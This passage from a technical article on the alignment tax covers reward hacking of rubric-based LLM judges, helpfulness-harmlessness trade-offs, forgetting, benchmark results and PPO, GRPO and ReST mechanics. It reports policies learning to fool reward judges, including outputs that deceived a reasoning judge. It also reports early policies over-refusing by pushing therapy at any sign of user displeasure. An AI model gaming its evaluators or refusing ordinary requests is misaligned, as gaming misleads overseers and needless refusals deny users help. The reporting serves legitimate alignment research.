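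A scorer from a different model family shares fewer of these blind spots. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward by checking answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. Three stronger models from different companies checked the same answers against the same rubrics. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, and this share rose to 65% by the end. Performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

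With a stronger model supplying the reward, the share of rejected criteria did not grow and HealthBench scores kept improving. But judges who compared answers without the rubric preferred the model from before training on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A second scorer that uses the same rubric can't detect losses the rubric doesn't measure.

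When two judges score a policy differently, how the gap between their scores changes during training is more informative than how large it is. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a protocol that scores the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. One judge may be more lenient, but a constant difference in leniency can't widen the gap.

Even a strong independent judge can fail. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained against judges that reason before scoring also earned high scores from the gold-standard judge, because they had learned to write outputs that deceived it. The same outputs scored highly with other language-model judges on a popular benchmark.

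### Asking people

Human raters provide a check that doesn't rely on another model. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with versions of the policy from different points in training and choose between their replies. They converted these choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The policy improved substantially, but by less than the preference model had predicted.

Part of that shortfall came from the test setup rather than from exploitation. The preference model had scored single replies to existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. When Bai and colleagues ran the preference model on the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. A fair comparison requires people and the reward model to judge the same outputs.

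People also make mistakes that training can exploit. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers may choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. Crowdworkers who don't know the number of electors could prefer the fluent but false explanation too. Raters need expertise or time to check factual and technical answers.

### When the goals conflict

A score can fall even if the reward model makes no mistakes, because training rewards more of something else. Bai and colleagues tested this by training preference models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would be right about half the time. So a model trained only on helpfulness that scores well below half has learned from those comparisons to prefer the more harmful reply.

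The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was much milder in large models trained on data for both. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times its usual weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

The policies showed the same tension early in the project, when many of them recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. They traced this partly to their data, in which crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies. These comparisons taught the model what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored well. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved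 the problem.

Researchers can therefore test for a conflict by scoring each goal separately and varying the balance between them. If every setting that improves one score worsens the other, there is a trade-off. If some settings improve both, the original loss came from a poor balance or from something else. A trade-off found this way has been shown only for the model size and dataset tested. The goals may still be compatible, since better examples of how to decline a request might improve both scores.

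### Is the ability forgotten or hidden?

Researchers usually look for forgetting by testing a model on unrelated tasks. But a lower score in French translation, for example, could mean either that the model has forgotten French or that it now adds a friendly introduction to every translation.

One of Wang's runs shows how large this effect can be. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had learned to put a marker before its final answer. Under one judge it stopped doing so, and between steps 51 and 100 at most 2% of its training answers had the marker. A scoring program that required the marker would have shown an almost total loss of arithmetic ability. Wang's program takes the last number in the answer when there is no marker, and by that rule accuracy on the held-out problems fell from 61% to 46.5%, a real but much smaller loss.

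Bai and colleagues had a similar problem with a gender bias test in which models completed sentences such as "The CEO was a". After training, the models were less than a tenth as likely to use a gendered word in these completions, so any measurement would have been mostly noise. They had to rewrite the test to get meaningful results.

The easiest check is to read the failed answers and count the refusals, cut-off responses and correct answers in an unexpected form. Wang checked 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the scoring program had marked wrong, and found that the program had misread 17 of them. This check catches only problems visible in the output, so it won't help when the model gives a plain wrong answer to a question it could answer if prompted differently.

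Few-shot prompting addresses that case. The tester puts a few worked examples in the prompt to show the model the task and the form the answer should take. The starting and trained models must get the same examples, because both may improve. If the gap between them closes, the trained model still has the ability, but the original prompt no longer brought it out.

The same comparison can explain an alignment bonus. Bai and colleagues' models with 13 and 52 billion parameters beat their pretrained versions when the prompt contained no examples, but only matched them when it contained a few. Alignment training probably made the models better at recognising what a task required, and the examples probably helped the pretrained models in the same way.

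If a gap remains when the prompt includes examples, the model may still have the ability, since the examples may not undo whatever is blocking it. A recovered score can also mislead if the examples teach the model the task. This is a bigger risk for a simple skill, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, than for facts that appear nowhere in the prompt.

### Recovering an ability by brief retraining

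A stronger test is to retrain the model briefly on the old task and see how much of its accuracy returns. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model learned one task and then a second. Within 150 steps of training on the second, accuracy on the first dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then retrained the model for one pass on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half, where it should have scored close to zero if the knowledge were gone. Accuracy recovered, so they concluded that the model had not lost the knowledge, and called the effect spurious forgetting.

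This reasoning works when the items are independent. Learning where one invented person was born doesn't help a model work out where another was born, so a correct answer about the second person must come from what the model already knew. But with a skill such as translation, practice on half of the sentences improves performance on the rest, so a fast recovery could be fast learning. Comparing the recovery with how quickly a similar model without the skill learns it would help to distinguish new learning from retained ability, although such a model is often hard to find.

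A lost ability sometimes returns without retraining on the old task. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two sets of invented biographies and then fine-tuned it only on new people. The new answers, such as home towns and employers, overlapped with those of the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed almost at once, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. Since the first set never reappeared in training, the model must have retained the facts it later recalled.

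Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift that moves all the old facts together, which hides them without erasing them. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts. The slow decline comes from separate changes to individual facts that build up over time. When the new answers overlapped with both sets of biographies, recall of both sets declined slowly and steadily, without a sudden collapse.

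The result of a single recovery test therefore depends on when the developer runs it. At the bottom of the collapse, most of the missing facts are recoverable. Much later, many of them could be gone even if the score is similar, so a developer who wants to tell these cases apart should repeat the test at several checkpoints.

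## How large has the measured tax been?

Recent studies of preference and safety training mostly find an average tax of 1 to 6 points over a handful of benchmarks. Results on individual tasks vary widely, with some losing up to 30 points and others improving. The studies differ in model, data, reward and starting point, so no single figure can be used to predict the tax for a new model.

### InstructGPT in 2022

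Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 with SFT and then with PPO, an online RL algorithm, and compared the results on public benchmarks. These are the scores out of 100 for the largest (175-billion-parameter) models when the prompt included worked examples. PPO-ptx is their method for reducing the tax.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
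| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Questions in a conversation (QuAC) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing the next sentence (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Judging what a passage implies (RTE) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

PPO lowered the score on SQuADv2 by 17.8 points and on translation by 13.4. But the RTE score rose by nearly 10 points, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 25% to 75%.

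Some of the loss may have come before the RL stage, since the SFT model was already 4.9 points worse than GPT-3 at translation. But PPO started from a different SFT model, which was trained for 2 passes over the contractors' answers instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in. The difference between the SFT and PPO scores therefore gives only a rough idea of how much RL itself lowered performance.

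Wordier answers could also explain part of the tax. The first three tests use the F1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and penalises extra words. If the reference is "25 to 44", the answer "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is correct and contains every reference word, but only 3 of its 12 words match, so its plain word-overlap F1 would be 40 out of 100.

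Worked examples in the prompt show the model how short an answer should be, so they should remove much of this effect. On SQuADv2, they reduced PPO's tax only from 20.6 points to 17.8. On DROP, they reduced PPO-ptx's tax from 12.3 points to 1.9, which suggests that the model had kept most of its ability on that task but didn't show it without examples.

### Mixing pretraining text into PPO

PPO-ptx keeps training the model on ordinary pretraining text during RL. Its objective is

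maximise E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(z) ],

with y drawn from the policy π and z from the pretraining text. The first part is the reward with a KL penalty. The second part rewards the model for assigning high probability to the text it originally learned from, and γ sets the weight of that term. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8, with eight pretraining examples for every output sampled in RL.

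This removed the SQuADv2 tax when the prompt contained examples, and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Translation recovered about three-quarters of its loss. The contractors' preferences changed little, so the model kept most of the improvement it was trained for.

A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for the pretraining term. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty probably worked less well because it applies only to outputs for the training prompts, while the pretraining term covers a much wider range of text.

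The extra text in PPO-ptx doubled the training time, so the method partly replaces a tax in the narrow sense with one in the broad sense. Even with that text, when Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version for twice as long, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

### Smaller models lose, larger ones gain

A month later, Bai and colleagues reported a different pattern in average accuracy across seven tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense. RLHF lowered the average in their smaller models but raised it in the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when prompts contained no examples. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was the only test that showed no gain.

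The same pattern appeared in programming. Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them the usual RLHF training for helpfulness and harmlessness, which contained very little code. The smaller models got worse at writing short Python functions, while the larger ones got better. The 52-billion-parameter model improved whether it had one attempt at each problem or a hundred. But its gain on bare requests was modest, and adding a couple of code examples to the original model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF.

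Model size may not be the whole explanation. Bai and colleagues point out that their human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models better than small ones.

InstructGPT doesn't fit the pattern either, since PPO's tax on SQuADv2, with examples in the prompt, was about 10 points at 1.3 and 6 billion parameters and almost 18 at 175 billion. The choice of tests could explain part of the disagreement, because Ouyang and colleagues saw their largest losses where the model had to write out an answer, while many of Bai and colleagues' tests were multiple choice. It can't explain all of it, because both projects tested HellaSwag and the scores moved in opposite directions. The projects also used different reward models, with 6 billion parameters at OpenAI and up to 52 billion at Anthropic, and only OpenAI used SFT on human-written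 answers. Neither project varied these factors one at a time.

### A stronger reward model with a higher tax

*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows how much the choice of reward can matter. Sungdong Kim and Minjoon Seo trained the same instruction-tuned model with PPO on several rewards. They measured the gain as the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a fixed competitor's. They measured the tax using a set of language tasks with no examples in the prompt.

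| Reward | Win rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| UltraRM-13B | 34.1% | 28.8 |
| StarlingRM-34B | 44.0% | 17.3 |
| Length of the answer | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| Hand-built formula | 37.2% | 34.9 |

Optimising StarlingRM-34B, the stronger of the two reward models, nearly doubled the win rate but halved the task score. Rewarding length alone raised the win rate by less than 1 point, with an alignment tax of 27.5.

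The hand-built formula had no tax and a higher win rate than UltraRM. It rewarded long, relevant and unrepetitive answers only for open-ended questions. For questions with a definite answer, it rewarded similarity to a reference answer that the reward models did not have. When Kim and Seo assigned the question types at random, the task score fell to 28.4, so the benefit depended on using the right rule for each question.

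The task score also measures word overlap, so it penalises a correct answer within a long paragraph. A drop from 34.9 to 17.3 is a serious problem for a user who wants a short answer, but it doesn't prove that the model lost half its ability.

### What a model can do and what it does by default

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, built a set of tests that separates these possibilities. It draws on 28 existing benchmarks and sorts the results into three groups:

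- **CAN** covers what a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
- **WILL** covers what it does by default, such as how often it refuses and how long its answers are.
- **HOW** covers how reliably it carries out instructions, such as keeping to a format, using tools and citing sources.

They trained seven instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, further on legal or medical data. The results therefore show the loss in performance from adapting an already aligned model, not from aligning it in the first place. All changes are percentages of the starting model's score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as 10%.

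SFT caused an average decline of 12.7%. DPO caused a decline of 2.4% to 2.7%, and a run with matched training data showed that the difference between SFT and DPO did not come mainly from the data. The decline was about 4% for online RL with GRPO, but this figure comes from preliminary runs on three mid-sized models with legal data only, so it is too uncertain to rank GRPO against DPO.

Standard benchmarks would have missed much of this. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a hard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on instruction following, but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests. Llama models lost up to 29.4% on the multilingual tests after SFT, and some models lost about 9% even after DPO. GRPO left CAN and WILL mostly intact, but the Llama model became noticeably worse at following instructions and keeping to a format.

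The largest changes were in default behaviour, where a decline isn't always a loss. SFT made the Gemma models' answers 39.3% less verbose, which a lawyer might prefer. Thede and colleagues also tested long prompts with the question cut off the end. After SFT, the Gemma models' score for responding to these prompts instead of refusing fell by 54.9%, but declining to answer a missing question can be sensible. The 12.7% average includes both results, so it overstates how much ability the models lost. Other changes in this group are clearly bad, such as the 7.1% fall in the Llama models' score for refusing unsafe requests after DPO.

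SFT's larger tax did not always come with larger gains. On a set of legal reasoning tasks, DPO improved the seven models by an average of 4.3%, compared with 2.3% for SFT. But SFT improved all seven models more than DPO did on a medical test of recognising claims about cause and effect.

Thede and colleagues found no consistent link between model size and forgetting, except that smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources. Switching from legal to general training data did not reliably reduce the losses, which suggests that forgetting isn't specific to professional fields.

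### The tax of preference training in current models

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of alignment training more directly in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. They used DPO to train two instruction-tuned models on human comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues, with separate runs for helpfulness and harmlessness. The gain is the increase in how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The tax is the average drop across five benchmarks, which cover knowledge, science questions, instruction following, programming and mathematics. Both are in percentage points.

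| Model and data | Gain, all pairs | Tax, all pairs | Gain, random 5% | Tax, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 3.76 | 5.35 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness | 8.67 | 5.42 | 7.00 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 3.33 | 2.31 | 1.92 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 8.06 | 1.49 | 3.46 | 0.70 |

Llama's tax was more than twice Qwen's on the same data, although their gains were similar. Most of Llama's loss was in instruction following and grade-school mathematics, which fell by 9.9 and 8.6 points with the helpfulness data, while general knowledge fell by only 2.6. Llama also dropped 3.7 points on the programming test, but that test has 164 problems, so the drop amounts to six problems and could easily be noise.

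For Llama, most of the tax came with the last part of the gain. A random 5% of the helpfulness pairs gave 84% of the full gain for 39% of the tax, and with harmlessness pairs the figures were 81% and 20%. Qwen's gain and tax grew more nearly in proportion. (Kim and colleagues' own method of choosing pairs did better than random selection.)

The gain measures only how the models rank existing answers, so it is weak evidence about the answers they write. Before training, both models gave the less harmful answer the higher probability on only about 45% of the harmlessness pairs. A model could score this low without usually writing harmful answers, since both answers in a pair may be unlike anything it would write.

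These taxes are consistent with Bai and colleagues' finding that small models lose ability, but the baseline also matters. Bai and colleagues started from pretrained models, which had a lot to gain from learning to follow requests. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had already learned to do that, so they had less room for a bonus to offset the losses.

Averages over five benchmarks can also miss the task a particular user cares about. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports the effect of a variant of DPO on three tasks over eight seeds. The average score fell by 30.16 for a routing task, by 3.52 for writing JSON (a structured data format), and by 0.55 for extracting information, a drop too small to distinguish from noise. Routing had the largest drop with every seed. Including examples of a task in training did not guarantee protection. The JSON score fell despite 171 related training pairs,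 while extraction had no detectable drop without any.

Alignment training can lower scores on other metrics even when it takes place during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI in the pretraining data can make a model better aligned, but average benchmark scores fell by 2 to 4 points. Knowledge and instruction following stayed about the same, while some reasoning scores dropped.

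### Is the tax often negative?

Some researchers expect alignment to improve capabilities more often than it harms them. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an online essay written soon after OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, argues that GPT-4 is both better aligned and far more useful than its pretrained version. It adds that every leading laboratory adopted RLHF, probably because its products would not have been competitive without it rather than out of concern for safety. The essay also cites Bai and colleagues' alignment bonus and the o1 models, which improved both at reasoning and at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training.

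If this holds in general, the incentive problem that worried Ouyang and colleagues disappears, because companies would use alignment techniques for commercial reasons even if they cared nothing for safety. The essay acknowledges that individual trade-offs would remain, but claims that some techniques can improve both sides at once.

One commenter replied that RLHF combines two kinds of training. Unless the instructions say otherwise, people comparing answers will probably reward both usefulness and good behaviour. Training only for usefulness might produce an even more capable model, and the difference between the two models would be the cost of safety. With π_H for a model trained only to be helpful and π_HH for one trained to be helpful and harmless, the total tax splits into two parts:

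M(π₀) − M(π_HH) = [ M(π₀) − M(π_H) ] + [ M(π_H) − M(π_HH) ].

Suppose the pretrained model scores 60, the model trained to be helpful scores 68, and the model trained to be both helpful and harmless scores 66. The total tax is −6, meaning the score rose overall, but adding harmlessness training still lowered it by 2 points. Comparing GPT-4 with its pretrained version measures only the total tax.

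This reply is right about what the evidence can show, and it also applies to the positive taxes. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful. InstructGPT's losses in translation and reading therefore come mainly from training for helpfulness, and are little evidence of how much training for safety lowers performance.

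Kim and colleagues' separate runs on helpfulness and harmlessness data come closer to isolating the effect of safety training. Harmlessness data lowered benchmark scores about as much as helpfulness data did for Llama, and slightly less than helpfulness data did for Qwen. These runs don't give the second bracket of the formula exactly, because they don't compare a helpful model with one trained to be both helpful and harmless. The benchmarks also contain few requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse, so they reveal little about needless refusals, which are one of the most common complaints about safety training.

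The essay replies to the commenter that, for some techniques, the gain in capability is part of how they work. It gives RLHF as the best example, since GPT-4 differs from its pretrained version in far more than what it refuses to say. That supports a negative total tax, but doesn't show that the harmlessness training contributed to the gain.

Another commenter argued that the comparison should include what else the money could buy. Suppose a laboratory can spend a million dollars on alignment training that improves a model by 3 points, or on other training that improves it by 5. Alignment training then has a measured tax of −3, but the laboratory gives up 2 points by choosing it. According to the essay's reply, alignment techniques may sometimes be the cheapest way to gain a capability. Benchmark scores from before and after alignment training don't show whether this is true, because they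 measure only the option the laboratory chose.

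## How do online reinforcement learning and self-training change a model?

The two methods differ mainly in how long they train on one set of samples before drawing new ones. Online RL replaces its samples after one or a few updates, while self-training may make hundreds of thousands of updates on the same set.

### The policy gradient

Online RL tries to raise the average reward J = E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from the policy π. The reward itself may be a black box, such as a program that marks answers right or wrong. But J is a sum over outputs of probability times reward, and the model's weights determine the probabilities. Differentiating that sum with respect to the weights gives the policy gradient:

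∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π.

Moving the weights along ∇ log π(y | x) makes y more probable. Each training step samples some outputs, multiplies each output's direction by its reward, and moves the weights a small distance along the average. Ronald Williams published this algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992.

If every output scores between 70 and 80, REINFORCE raises the probability of whatever it samples, including the worst outputs. Subtracting a baseline of 75 from each reward fixes this, because outputs that score below 75 then become less likely. The reward minus the baseline is called the "advantage". The baseline reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average, since probabilities always add up to one and E[ ∇ log π(y | x) ] is therefore zero.

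The formula requires on-policy data, meaning outputs sampled from the current model. After a single update, the existing samples come from a slightly older model.

### One update of PPO

Generating text is slow, so it would save time to make several updates on each batch of samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to do this safely. With a language model, the procedure is:

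1. **Sample.** Save a copy of the current policy, π_old, and use it to write outputs for a batch of prompts.
2. **Score.** Run the reward model on each complete output, and subtract a KL penalty at every token.
3. **Compute the advantage.** A separate network, the value model, predicts the reward still to come from each point in the output. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the result was than this prediction.
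4. **Change the probabilities.** Raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower the rest.
5. **Limit the step.** Stop rewarding changes that take a token's probability too far from its value under π_old.

Steps 4 and 5 both follow from one objective. Write ρ for a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old, and A for its advantage. PPO then maximises

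E[ min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ],

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a good token stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%, and a bad token stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so training can still correct it. Clipping is not a hard limit, because one large step can overshoot it.

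Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, and −0.39 without clipping or a penalty. Reusing samples without such a limit can therefore severely harm a policy, although language models may be less fragile than these small robot controllers.

### One update of GRPO

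The value model in PPO is usually about as large as the policy, and it's hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. GRPO samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another. Output i, with reward rᵢ, has the advantage

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

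GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so training discourages a correct calculation in a wrong answer as much as the mistake itself. If all G outputs have the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The probability ratio and clipping work as in PPO, but GRPO subtracts the KL penalty from the objective instead of from the reward.

The DeepSeekMath model was trained with 64 outputs per question and one update per batch. The policy is still identical to π_old at that update, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. GRPO is then nearly the same as REINFORCE with a normalised reward and a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, because an output's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group.

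### Grow and Improve in ReST

ReST, the self-training method of Gulcehre and colleagues, separates sampling from training. In the Grow step, the current policy generates many outputs for each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The dataset combines these outputs with the original human examples. For German-to-English translation, one Grow step produced 100 candidates per sentence, or 16 million in all.

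The Improve steps train on this fixed dataset. Each step fine-tunes the policy only on examples with a reward above a threshold τ, which rises from one step to the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the thresholds were 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, though shorter runs skipped the lowest ones. A higher threshold leaves better but fewer examples, so each step continues from the previous model at a lower learning rate to limit overfitting. After the last Improve step, another Grow step can start from the new policy.

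Each Improve step minimises the filtered loss

J(θ) = E[ F(x, y; τ) · L(x, y; θ) ], with (x, y) drawn from the dataset,

where θ stands for the model's weights, and F is 1 if the reward exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. (J is now a loss to reduce, not a reward to raise.) L can be any of several losses, but ordinary SFT loss gave the highest rewards. With that choice, Gulcehre and colleagues split the gradient into two parts:

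∇J(θ) = −E[ λ · E_model[ F · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ] + (1 − λ) · E_human[ F · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ] ].

λ is the share of the dataset that the model wrote. E_model averages over outputs from the policy as it was at the last Grow step, and E_human averages over the human examples. Training subtracts the gradient of the loss, which cancels the minus sign.

At the first update, the samples come from the current policy, so the model part is a policy gradient with the filter F in place of the reward's value. An output that barely passes the threshold therefore gets the same weight as a perfect one. At later updates, the policy has changed but the samples haven't, and the formula doesn't correct for this. Each Improve step ran for 500,000 updates, so for most of that time the model was training on samples from an earlier version of itself. The human part keeps the policy close to the original data, although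 human examples also have to pass the threshold.

### One prompt and four answers

Suppose a small policy has five possible translations of "Der Zug hat Verspätung", each with a probability of 20%. It samples four of them, and a reward model scores these between 0 and 1. The table compares one GRPO update with one update on the answers that score above 0.7. (The scores are invented. The policy has one adjustable number per answer, and both updates use the same step size and average over all four samples.)

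| Translation | Score | GRPO advantage | Probability after GRPO | Filter | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train is late. | 0.92 | +1.36 | 27% | 1 | 23% |
| The train has a delay. | 0.76 | +0.37 | 21% | 1 | 23% |
| The train has lateness. | 0.64 | −0.37 | 18% | 0 | 18% |
| The bus is late. | 0.48 | −1.36 | 14% | 0 | 18% |
| The train is delayed. | not sampled | none | 20% | none | 18% |

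GRPO distinguishes between all four answers, while filtering only separates the two good ones from the two bad ones. Filtering makes the bad answers less probable only indirectly, because the good ones take up more of the total probability. "The train is delayed" loses probability for the same reason, despite being a good translation. GRPO leaves that answer's probability almost unchanged, because the advantages in a group add up to zero.

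If GRPO made a second update on these samples, only the two middle answers would contribute, because clipping would exclude the other two. If we treat each answer as a single token, "The train is late" now has 1.37 times its old probability and "The bus is late" has 0.69 times. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 1.2 and 0.8. If GRPO drew four new answers instead, there would be a 58% chance that they included "The train is delayed", and its score would then affect the update.

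ReST would keep training on the filtered answers. With enough updates, the policy would give the two good translations 50% each and everything else almost nothing. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would then leave only "The train is late". At 0.95 no answer would remain and the prompt would drop out of training, which is a particular risk for difficult sentences. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried thresholds based on each sentence's own candidates, which avoid this problem, and got similar results.

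### How often to draw new samples

Many methods lie between a single round of self-training and fully online RL. This table arranges them roughly by how often they draw new samples.

| Method | When it draws new samples | What it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| One-round self-training | once, from the starting model | good samples |
| ReST | at each Grow step, before several Improve steps | good samples and human examples |
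| ReST-EM | at the start of each round, for a few rounds | good samples |
| Iterative SFT | at the start of each pass over the prompts | good samples |
| RAFT | for each batch of prompts | good samples |
| PPO | for each batch of prompts, usually before several updates | all samples |
| GRPO | for each batch of prompts, before one or a few updates | all samples |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | at every update | good samples |

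ReST-EM is a variant of ReST for problems with checkable answers. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, derived it from expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical method that alternates between reweighting data and refitting a model. In each round, the current policy π_t writes solutions, and training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) · log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π_t.

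When rewards are either 0 or 1, filtering by reward means fine-tuning on the correct solutions. Every threshold between 0 and 1 keeps the same solutions, so there is no reason to raise the threshold in steps as ReST does. Singh and colleagues generated 32 solutions for each mathematics problem and kept at most 10 correct ones, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data.

More rounds may help more than a larger first batch. In mathematics, one round with three times the usual number of solutions gave 40.3% accuracy, compared with 41.9% after three ordinary rounds. Singh and colleagues did not repeat such runs, so a gap this small could be noise.

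RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, samples several answers to each prompt in a batch, fine-tunes on the highest-scoring ones and moves on to the next batch. Gulcehre and colleagues describe it as ReST with one Improve step per Grow step. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, note that RAFT is also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but Singh and colleagues use that name for a method with only one round.

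### When fine-tuning is online RL

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong answers then drop out of the policy gradient, which becomes

∇J = E[ ∇ log π(y | x), counted only if y is correct ], with y drawn from π.

SFT makes the same update on the correct answers, so fine-tuning on them is a form of online RL if the model generates new ones before every update. Shenfeld and colleagues call this algorithm "1–0 REINFORCE", after its two reward values.

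The match is exact only if each problem's weight is proportional to how often the model solves it. ReST-EM keeps at most 10 solutions per problem, which gives hard problems more weight than the policy gradient would.

Researchers therefore disagree about what to call the methods in between. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) presents RAFT as an alternative to traditional RL, while Xiong and colleagues call it "arguably the most basic RL algorithm". Both descriptions are reasonable, since RAFT uses the SFT loss but draws new samples almost as often as PPO. An alignment tax experiment that compares "SFT" with "RL" may therefore be changing several things at once.

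### What else changes along the scale

The most obvious difference is the age of the samples. PPO's probability ratio partly corrects for old samples. Xiong and colleagues made RAFT++ by adding this ratio and PPO's clipping to RAFT, which raised their model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 52.3% to 56.1%. With the ratio but no clipping, the model did worse than with plain RAFT, probably because a few extreme ratios dominated the updates.

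GRPO and PPO use bad samples, while self-training normally discards them. With fresh samples and right-or-wrong rewards, this difference doesn't change the average direction of the update. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 is the same as doubling the reward and subtracting a constant baseline, which has no effect on average. But each actual update uses only a few samples, and an answer that happens not to be sampled can lose probability, as "The train is delayed" did.

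Xiong and colleagues saw a similar effect over whole training runs. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, and its KL divergence from the starting policy also rose faster. But its entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, soon collapsed. Its progress slowed, and GRPO narrowly overtook it, with a best accuracy of 56.3%. Loosening the upper clipping limit kept RAFT++'s entropy steadier and improved its later results, which supports the view that it had stopped exploring.

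Training on wrong answers does not always help. When Xiong and colleagues ran REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1, removing prompts for which every sampled answer was wrong improved results more than any other change they tested. GRPO ignores such prompts automatically.

Methods also limit drift from the starting model in different ways. PPO and GRPO usually include a KL penalty, but Shenfeld and colleagues ran GRPO without one. The basic version of ReST has no KL penalty and relies on human examples instead. ReST-EM uses neither, but returns to the pretrained model at the start of each round and fine-tunes it on the newest solutions. Restarting this way worked substantially better than continuing from the previous round's model on a coding benchmark outside the training data, and gave similar results on the training task. Online RL can also retain human data, as PPO-ptx does by mixing in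 pretraining text.

The main practical argument for self-training is that it needs less compute. PPO normally needs four models during training: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference policy for the KL penalty. GRPO needs three. With ReST, developers can generate and score the whole dataset in advance, then load only the policy for fine-tuning. They can also inspect the highest-scoring samples for signs that the reward model has scored them too highly before training on any of them.

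Self-training doesn't necessarily need fewer samples than online RL. In Gulcehre and colleagues' comparison, online RL used 24 million distinct samples, while ReST used 16 million with one Grow step and 32 million with two. ReST saves computation by training on each sample many times, but this means it keeps training on samples from an earlier version of the model.

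## Which pays less when the reward is a learned model?

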